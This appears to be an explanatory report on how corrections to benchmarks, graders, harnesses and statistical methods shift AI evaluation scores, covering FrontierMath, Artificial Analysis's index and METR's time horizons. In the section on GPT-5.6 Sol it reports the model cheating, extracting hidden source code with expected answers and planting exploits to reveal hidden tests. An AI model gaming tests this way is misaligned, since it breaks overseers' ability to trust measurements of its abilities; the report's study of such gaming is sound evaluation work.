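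| Replacing the whole test | No | A new run, or a statistical estimate |

### FrontierMath's faulty problems

FrontierMath is a collection of hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, which is marked right or wrong. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

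In a notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the organisation reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It thought most of the flags were right, and promised new scores once people had checked them. It released the corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these counts:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 |
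|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The update affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. The share of a model's old results that were wrong could be smaller, because a mistake in the answer key made no difference to its score on problems it would have failed anyway.

Scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar after FrontierMath was corrected, according to the Epoch AI posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A simple example suggests why. Suppose correct answers to a third of the problems are always marked wrong, and that these problems are as hard as the others. A model that can solve 60% of sound problems scores 40%, and one that can solve 75% scores 50%. After the correction, they score 60% and 75%. Both scores rise by half, so the order stays the same, but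 the gap grows from 10 points to 15. If one model is a year older than the other, the corrected benchmark shows faster progress over that year, although neither model has changed.

The faults may also have made the benchmark look harder than it was. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and estimated that even endless repetition would solve fewer than half of them. All the models with recorded results had together solved 57%, and he guessed that repeated runs of all of them would level off below 70%. Epoch AI later flagged about a third of the problems as fatally flawed, so errors in the answer keys probably explain part of the apparent ceiling. The 70% ceiling and the share of flawed problems may match by accident, since the ceiling was a guess about what existing models could do.

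Tier 4 scores are especially sensitive to corrections because the tier is small. Two of its 43 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the 41 private ones. Every Tier 4 figure in OpenAI's Astra announcement matches a whole number of problems out of 41. Astra's 97.6% is 40 problems, and the three figures for Claude Fable 5.1 are 36, 32 and 34. One corrected answer can therefore move a model's score by 2.4 points.

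Epoch AI posted version 2 scores for "a selection of notable models" and planned to add Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Pro models. It also kept version 1 available. Models it hasn't rescored have only version 1 results, which will usually be lower than their version 2 results would be. Comparing one of these models with one from after June 2026 makes the newer model look better than it is.

### When old answers can be re-marked

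Maintainers can regrade models' saved answers if they changed only the expected answer to a problem, but not if they rewrote the question. Epoch AI counts the two kinds of correction together in its changelog.

Artificial Analysis, a private company that tests and ranks AI models, often regrades old results. It is best known for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. The version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a correction to SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. The grader had stopped each program after 60 seconds, so some correct but slow programs failed. In September 2026 the company raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results. In November it regraded every model on CritPt v2, a physics test, after that benchmark's developers improved the grading.

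In August 2026 Artificial Analysis also replaced the language models that marked answers on three of its tests with a newer model that agreed well with human judges. It reported that most models' index scores changed by less than a point and that the same models stayed at the top (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The largest change was a gain of 2.7 points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The company moved all its published scores to the new version, so readers could still compare them. The three tests are only part of the index, so small changes in the total could hide larger ones in the tests. A test with a 10% weight would have to move by 10 points to shift the total by one.

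Maintainers sometimes have to change a grader that has nothing wrong with it. Artificial Analysis has twice replaced a Google model as grader because Google was withdrawing it from use. For a customer-service test, Artificial Analysis chose an open model to play the customer so that the same checkpoint would remain available.

The same problem affects the models being tested, since nobody can rerun a model once its developer has shut it down.

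### Removing tasks

Removing tasks is the easiest change to apply to old results, because the maintainers only have to recalculate the scores without them. Artificial Analysis did this with Terminal-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. It removed tasks that relied on outside software that caused problems, which left 44.

Removing tasks that every model failed can't change the ranking, but removing tasks that only some models passed can. Suppose model P was marked right on 30 of 50 problems and model Q on 28, and the maintainers then remove seven problems with wrong answer keys. P had been marked right on five of the seven and Q on none, so P now has 25 out of 43 (58%) and Q has 28 out of 43 (65%).

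In the five passes it lost, P may have matched the wrong answer keys by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the problems, which happens easily when a mistake is a natural one, or because the keys were in its training data. Maintainers who delete faulty tasks without first checking which models matched the wrong keys throw away some of the best evidence of leaked answers.

### Changing the harness

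When the harness changes, old attempts can't be compared with new ones, because a saved attempt doesn't show what the model would have done with other tools or more time. Cursor, for example, had to run each model again after it changed its harness to prevent copying.

Artificial Analysis used three versions of Terminal-Bench in 2026. For Terminal-Bench Hard, it stopped a model after 100 rounds of commands or a million tokens of input (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). In June it switched to Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 tasks, up to 250 rounds and no token limit. In September it switched to Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 66 tasks and different agent software. Comparing one model family's scores across all three would mix gains in ability with changes in tasks, limits and software. The company found that the limits it set for the first two versions had no consistent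 effect on performance, but that finding doesn't separate the effects of new tasks and new agent software.

Some changes to the set-up come from outside the benchmark. Many testers reach a model through another company's servers, and Epoch AI found that several such companies returned errors or cut answers short. Epoch AI counted these responses as failures in its experiment. One provider never received the setting for how hard the model should think, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high effort. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between scores through its own connection and the standard one on a customer-service benchmark.

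Epoch AI saw more of these faults with a newer model than with established ones, and providers tend to fix them over time. An open model's score can therefore rise in the weeks after its release even though the benchmark and the weights are the same. Any improvement will look larger if testers rerun only that model.

Developers and testers can also report different scores when nobody has revised anything. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take three points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to the settings but couldn't determine the exact cause because testers often don't publish their prompts. A reader who saw 65% at launch and 55% in a later database might think that somebody had corrected the score.

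### How an index can reorder models that haven't changed

An index combines several benchmarks, so its maintainers can change how models rank by replacing a benchmark or giving one more weight. In this invented example, three models have taken three tests, and their results stay fixed.

| Model | Coding | Knowledge | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Y | 70 | 56 | 60 |
| Z | 60 | 62 | 50 |

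| Index | X | Y | Z | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half coding, half knowledge | 65 | 63 | 61 | X |
| One quarter coding, three quarters knowledge | 57.5 | 59.5 | 61.5 | Z |
| Half science, half knowledge | 45 | 58 | 56 | Y |

Each model leads one of the three indexes. The second index uses the same two tests as the first but weights them differently. If *w* is the weight on coding and 1 − *w* the weight on knowledge, X leads Z by 20*w* − 12(1 − *w*) points, so X is ahead only when *w* is above 37.5%. The third index replaces coding with science, and X drops from first place to last, 13 points behind Y.

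A model that beats another on every test ranks ahead of it whatever the weights, but top models seldom have such a lead. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, no model came first on all nine tests, so the order at the top depends partly on the weights that Artificial Analysis chose.

### Intelligence Index version 5

Artificial Analysis went through nine numbered versions of its index between January and November 2026. Claude Opus 5 led in early August with 63, and Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon led at the end of October with 59. The company had made the index harder in between, so a plot of the top score by date would wrongly suggest that the best AI got worse over the autumn.

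The largest revision, version 5, came out in late October. Tests that had already been in the index kept half of the weight, some of them slightly upgraded. The other half went to new or rebuilt tests:

| New or rebuilt test in version 5 | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in open-source projects | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific tasks on a command line | 15% |
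| HLE-Diamond | Answers 1,000 hard questions | 10% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves physics problems | 10% |

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, shows how much replacing a test can change what a score means. A grader that only runs tests would accept any repair that works. FrontierCode 2.0 also has a language model judge the change against a rubric, and a change that fails any one essential check scores zero. Scores are low. The best model with published weights got 28%, which can't be meaningfully compared with a pass rate from an older coding benchmark.

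Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, entered version 4 of the index in fourth place. A week later it fell to ninth on version 5, Pearl (2026) reported for Gizmodo in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12.

The 12-point gap counts Kimi as an open-weight model, but Moonshot hadn't yet released its weights and didn't plan to until 4 November. According to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Kimi scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5, then the leader, scored 58. The best models whose weights people could already download scored 32, so without Kimi the gap was 26 points.

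A point on version 5 may also represent a smaller difference between models than a point on version 4. Models usually score higher at higher effort settings, and the spread between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points on version 4 to 29 on version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the spread doubled to 20. If version 5 stretches all differences by that much, the old gap of 3 points would become 4.4 to 6. This estimate is rough because extra effort may raise scores more on the new tests than on the old ones, but it suggests that stretching explains only some of the increase in the gap. Stretching can't explain a fall in rank, because multiplying every difference by the same amount leaves the order unchanged.

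### Why did Kimi fall?

Artificial Analysis had a good reason for the revision, since developers can train on public questions and answers, on purpose or by accident. The company has been giving more weight to tests whose tasks or answers it keeps private. These tests made up 40% of the weight in version 4.2, twice their share in version 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Their share rose to 45% in version 4.3, according to a company post reproduced by the newsletter The Code, and to 60% in version 5. The section after next discusses the merits of secret tasks.

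The results on the individual tests only partly fit the explanation that Moonshot tuned its model to public tests. If it had, using more private tests would expose this. IT之家 draws roughly that conclusion, writing that the revision removed scores gained by optimising for public questions.

IT之家 found the widest gaps on HLE-Diamond, where Kimi scored 37% against 68% for Opus 5.5, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, the best result. Artificial Analysis lists neither test as private. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 3.1 points of the 12-point gap between Kimi and Opus 5.5. Terminal-Bench-Science can account for at most 4.4 points, since no model beat Astra on it. On FrontierCode 2.0, which has private tasks, Kimi scored 25.5%, almost the same as the 25.7% of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The 28% score on that test came from another Chinese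 model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

This doesn't rule out tuning by Moonshot. A new public test is nearly as good as a secret one, because developers haven't had time to train on it. Kimi also had the best score of any model, 67%, on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, which had been in the index since September. It could have scored that well because it was tuned to the test or because it is good at using a terminal.

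The physicist Stephen Hsu, whom Pearl quotes, offered another explanation. He thought American models were ahead in mathematics and science, and wrote that the Chinese laboratories he had talked to "have not prioritized this area at all". The wide gaps on the two science-heavy tests fit this well. IT之家 also points to the heavier weight on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. These tasks went from about 40% of the index to about 60%, by a count of the listed weights. Kimi leads one of the agentic tests, so the change in weight explains less on its own.

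Hsu's explanation seems at least as good as tuning, though both can be true. Separating them would require comparing Kimi's results on public science questions that are several months old with its results on new science questions of the same difficulty. If Kimi trailed the American models equally on both sets, the cause would be weakness in science. If it kept up on the old questions but trailed on the new ones, tuning or leaked answers would be the better guess.

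### Putting old and new versions on one scale

Rerunning every old model on every new test costs a lot, and maintainers rarely do it in full. Raschka (2026) keeps a gallery of language models with their index scores in *AA Intelligence Index*. On 2 November 2026, only 15 of the 87 models he could match to an Artificial Analysis page had a version 5 total. He keeps the version 4.3.2 totals in a separate field. If a model has no version 5 total, he lists it as missing, even if it has an older score.

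Another option is to estimate how models compare when they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates an ability for each student and a difficulty for each exam. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar idea to models and benchmarks, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the method. Artificial Analysis introduced its own version, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. The Progress Index covers the main language models since November 2022, and the company uses it to chart progress in *AI Trends*.

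In the simplest form, a model with ability *C* on a test of difficulty *D* has an expected score of

1 / (1 + exp(*D* − *C*))

so it scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty and 73% when its ability is one unit higher. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an old test, and a new model scored 73% on a new one. Nobody ran either model on the other test, but a third model took both and scored 73% on the old test and 50% on the new. The new test must then be one unit harder. The old model's ability equals the difficulty of the old test, and the new model's ability is two units above it. If the new model had taken the old test, it would have scored about 88%.

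The comparison depends on the third model. Suppose it would have scored 50% on the old test without leaked answers in its training data, but got 73% with them. The two tests are then equally hard, and the new model is only one unit ahead of the old one. The leak made the new test look harder, so the method overestimated the new model's ability, even though that model's own score wasn't inflated. Using many linking models and many benchmarks reduces this error, but doesn't remove it if older tests have generally leaked more than newer ones. The formula also assumes a single kind of ability, which poorly describes a model that leads on terminal tasks and trails badly on science.

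### What a higher score after a correction means

If a benchmark's maintainers re-mark a model's old answers and its score goes up, the old score was too low. The model didn't improve, and the date of the correction isn't evidence of when it gained the ability. Someone who wrote in May that a model could solve 40% of FrontierMath was wrong about the model if its corrected score is 60%, even though 40% was its score on the test at the time.

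If the maintainers reran the model, a change in its score is weaker evidence of the correction's effect, because the new run may have had better tools, a larger budget or a more reliable connection. On CORE-Bench, for example, Opus 4.5 got a new scaffold as well as corrected grading.

If a correction raises every model's score by about the same proportion, the most likely cause is a set of tasks that no model could pass. If one model gains much more than the rest, as Muse Spark 1.2 did in August, the old grader may have marked its answers wrong because of how they were written, or the new grader may be too lenient with them. Reading a sample of the answers whose marks changed would show which.

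Corrections also tend to raise scores because developers have reason to complain when their model's correct answer gets no credit, but not when its wrong answer passes. Most of the grading fixes that Artificial Analysis describes give credit for correct work that the old grader had failed, such as slow programs and customer-service conversations that went wrong and then recovered. A maintainer who reviews only failures will find only errors that lowered scores, and fixing those alone can make the overall score less accurate. A rise is more convincing when the maintainers checked the passes as carefully as the failures and report how many of each they overturned.

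## How did recomputation change METR's time horizons?

METR, a Berkeley non-profit, expresses a model's ability as a length of time, called its time horizon. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported in April 2026 that Wall Street investors were studying METR's chart of these horizons against release dates for signs that the boom was speeding up or fading. During 2026 METR replaced part of its task set and corrected a mistake in its statistics. It then tested a model whose horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

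### From pass rates to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the time-horizon chart.

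METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. If METR has no usable human time for a task, someone estimates it. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

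METR assumes that the chance of success, *p*, falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the *h* and β that make a model's recorded passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one family can't dominate the result. The horizon at any other success rate *p* follows from the same two numbers:

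horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is roughly 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6. With *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the formula gives pass rates of 98% on one-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is 12 hours × 0.099, or about 1 hour 11 minutes. If β were 1.2 instead, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours 47 minutes.

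METR calculates the speed of progress separately, by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The line's slope determines how long horizons take to double. Multiplying every horizon by the same number would shift the line up or down without changing the doubling time. A revision changes the doubling time only if it changes the horizons of old and new models by different factors.

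### January 2026: a new set of tasks

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Most of the removals and alterations dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to game. METR also switched from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed.

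The new tasks required new runs, and METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some models were no longer available. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too far behind the leading models at release to affect the trend. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks in the old harness just before both models were withdrawn.

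| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The harness explains little of the changes. METR ran three models on the new tasks in both harnesses and got nearly identical horizons, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. It attributes them mainly to the tasks and random variation between runs.

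Recomputation lowered the time horizons of the older models in the table and raised those of the newer ones, which makes the trend steeper. The first GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out about 29 months apart. On the old figures, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 138 minutes between them, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On the new figures, it grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. GPT-4's drop of 1.9 minutes and GPT-5's gain of 76 minutes each added about 0.6 of a doubling.

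Across all the models the effect was similar:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes the change since 2023 as 20% faster progress, because the doubling time is about a fifth shorter. The difference looks bigger over a year, when horizons grow 4.6-fold if they double every 165 days and 6.9-fold if they double every 131 days.

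The growth rate for the whole seven years didn't change, but METR calculated it by combining old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which had no new estimates, with new ones for later models. Lowering GPT-4's horizon makes growth slower from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and faster afterward, and the two effects roughly cancel over the full period. METR notes that the combined points fit a straight line slightly less well.

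METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty, so the 131-day and 165-day figures measure progress on slightly different things, and the first is not a corrected version of the second. The new figure falls just inside the old one's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR discounts that comparison because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the old tasks are still there.

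### March 2026: a mistaken penalty

On 3 March METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curve. It had intended to choose the *h* and β that made the results most likely. Its program instead maximised

10 × (log-likelihood of the results) − β²

where the log-likelihood is higher the better the curve matches the passes and failures. The subtracted term penalises steep slopes, so every curve came out a little too flat.

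A flatter curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon. The model passes most of the tasks, and the suite has few tasks long enough to make it fail. Its results on shorter tasks therefore largely determine the curve, which METR has to extend to the point where it crosses 50%. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks. The curve through that point reaches 50% at 10.1 hours with β = 0.6 and at 12.4 hours with β = 0.55. If the penalty lowered β from 0.6 to 0.55, removing it would cut the horizon by 19%.

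For a weak model, the same error shortens the estimated horizon instead of lengthening it. If the model passes only 20% of one-minute tasks, the curve crosses 50% at about 6 seconds with the steeper slope and 4.8 seconds with the flatter one. In a later post on its modelling assumptions, METR reports the same pattern in its real results, where the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

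The penalty had therefore exaggerated growth, and removing it moved the trend slightly in the opposite direction from the January revision. If GPT-5 had lost the full 20% of its time horizon and GPT-4 nothing, the doubling time between them would have risen from 4.9 months to 5.2.

METR didn't have to run any model again because it had saved the result of every attempt. The penalty is still in the program, but METR multiplied the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has almost no effect.

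### Other ways to analyse the same attempts

Finding one mistake led METR to look for other choices that might matter. Its post focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was the longest at the time and so depended most on assumptions about tasks longer than those in the suite.

| How the horizon is calculated | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
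| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
| Using one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Using private tasks only and correcting for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because giving the model extra passes shortens its 50% horizon. The curve predicts that a model with a 12-hour horizon almost never fails a very short task, but real models sometimes do. Those failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Counting them as passes makes the curve steeper again. The 80% horizon then nearly doubles to more than two hours, as one would expect from a better model.

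METR tested each method by leaving out a family of tasks and predicting the results on it. Using one slope for all models predicted best, and this method gives a horizon about 30% below the official one.

The private-only figure leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, with their solutions, and so could have leaked into a model's training data. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of long machine-learning tasks in a benchmark called RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had passed four of them between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 passed three every time and the fourth 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in simple checks. These tasks involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at.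 METR's explanation, that a few tasks can swing the result, seems more likely than leakage, but it also makes the measure look less reliable.

The human times are also rough. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times therefore tend to be overestimates. To correct for this, METR added extra random error to the times, measured how much the horizon grew and extrapolated back to zero error. The method is shaky, since the same amount of added error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

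METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so even the shortest horizon in the table falls inside it. Most of the alternatives METR tried lower recent horizons, but others raise them. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included failed human attempts, which raised horizons by 28 to 47%. An attempt abandoned after six hours, for example, is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. METR had left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

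### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The next month it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run in its usual harness (METR, 2026). In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

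| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | more than 270 h | not given |

A model's time horizon can depend heavily on how METR scores cheating. A hypothetical model might make ten attempts at long tasks, passing two honestly, failing four and cheating on four. Its pass rate is 20% if METR counts the cheats as failures, 60% if it counts them as successes and 33% (two of six) if it leaves them out. METR's longest tasks take a person less than 30 hours. If a model passes 60% of even those, the curve stays above 50% throughout the data, and METR has to extend it well past the longest task to find the horizon. A slight change in slope then moves the horizon by days or weeks.

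Counting cheats as failures may well put the horizon too low, since Cursor's sealed harness showed that a model can often solve the tasks it cheats on. Any cheats that METR misses raise the figure. Counting cheats as successes treats finding the hidden tests as doing the work.

Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR also suspects that the wording of its instructions affects how often a model cheats. If so, even the 11.3-hour estimate depends partly on the test harness.

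METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend, it judged that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. Relying on the trend was reasonable as a stopgap, but it means METR's judgment of Sol can't also be evidence that the trend continued.

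### Too few long tasks

METR can only estimate the upper limit of a model's ability if the model fails some tasks. The journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made that limit difficult to estimate. He concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. METR researcher David Rein acknowledged the uncertainty: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR (2026) also acknowledged in its February progress report that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated.

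Another weakness of the long tasks is that METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The other 26 rely on estimates. If those estimates are systematically too long or too short, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. One of the original paper's main authors makes this point in a list of the measure's limitations that METR published, and credits it to a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

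This matters more over short periods than long ones. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is 6 hours instead of 12, there has been one fewer doubling. GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was a second or two, so there have been about 14 doublings since then, and removing one lengthens the doubling time by roughly 7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about an hour, so there were 3.6 doublings in that year, and removing one lengthens the doubling time from 3.3 months to 4.6. The METR author also argues that such an error matters little over the long run, where task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, but that argument doesn't apply to claims about a single year.

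### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His main complaints are that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR had already acknowledged much of the criticism of the tasks, including that a program has to be able to score every task and that no task involves working with other people or agents.

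METR's author concedes that the best engineers would be faster than the people METR hired for its human sample, and says that consistency mattered most. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis mostly supports him. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly affect the doubling time. But if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

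Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the existing suite would still have plenty of headroom if models had to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. He is right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean people can hand 12-hour tasks to a model. But METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The 80% horizon isn't much of an independent check either, because METR derives it from the same *h* and β.

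METR's horizons can now be compared with data from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He adds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predict.

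The horizon is certainly much lower. A rough calculation that puts each of OpenAI's ranges at its midpoint and runs METR's curve through the two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. METR's standard method gave GPT-5.6 Sol 11.3 hours in June. But the rough calculation also implies a doubling about every five months, which isn't far from METR's trend. The 80% horizon on the same curve rises only from 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's point, but both figures are far below the shortest tasks in OpenAI's data, so they are weak evidence.

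METR's author acknowledges that the gap in level exists partly because developers train heavily on tasks that a program can grade. Choosing a research direction is much harder to grade.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and partly addresses both complaints. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks also make the missing human times harder to collect, since someone has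 to be paid to spend weeks on each task.

### What held up

The long-run doubling time has been the most stable figure. It was 196 days both before and after the January revision, and in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A METR author says the work was always meant to measure the slope and that he has "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Growth since 2024 has been faster than the long-run average on both sets of tasks, though how much faster depends on the tasks.

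Time horizons can double at a steady rate without ability improving steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the 2-to-30-minute range, a small change in a model's pass rate should also shift its estimated horizon a lot, which may partly explain why the two GPT-4 estimates fell so far in January.

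METR's forecast from the slope has held up less well. In January its author still stood by the original extrapolation, in which models reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Opus 4.6's horizon in February 2026 was 12 hours, which is 3.8 doublings short of that. At the slow rate, doubling every 196 days, models would reach one working month in early 2028. Doubling every 131 days, they would reach it in mid-2027. Even starting from 5 hours, the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, the slow rate gives late 2028. For the original date to be right, growth would have to slow well below the long-run rate, or the recent horizons would have to be too high by more than METR's interval allows.

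## What do frozen evaluations protect against?

In early 2026 METR changed its tasks, harness and curve-fitting, and the time horizons of several models shifted although the models had not changed. A frozen evaluation prevents this because its designers choose the tasks, grader and harness in advance and don't change them, so a later change in scores should come from the models or from chance.

Many evaluations that people call frozen are only partly frozen. Every tester of GPQA-Diamond uses the same 198 questions, but Epoch AI compared four programs for running them and found that each worded the instructions differently. The default temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, ranged from 0 to 1.

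### What designers can freeze

| Part | What freezing it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Scores that move because the questions got easier or harder | Developers can train on the tasks |
| Answers | Re-marking that helps some models more than others | Wrong answers stay in the key |
| Grader | Marking that becomes stricter or more lenient | The grader may misjudge some models more than others |
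| Harness | Better tools or longer time limits that pass for a better model | A new model may need tools the harness lacks |
| Analysis plan | Picking the formula or the subset of tasks after seeing the results | A poor formula stays in use |
| Stopping rule | Adding attempts until the result looks good | A test that was too short stays too short |

Designers often forget to freeze the analysis and the stopping rule. METR got time horizons between about 5 and 12 hours from the same attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, depending on how it analysed them, so a tester who chooses the analysis afterwards can change the result a lot. If a tester compares two equally good models, checks the gap after each tenth of the planned attempts, and stops as soon as it passes the usual 5% significance test, they will declare a winner about 19% of the time.

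For *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) ran their study in six stages and froze the prompts, code and analysis scripts before each one. They amended their plan 17 times, but logged each amendment before seeing the results it affected.

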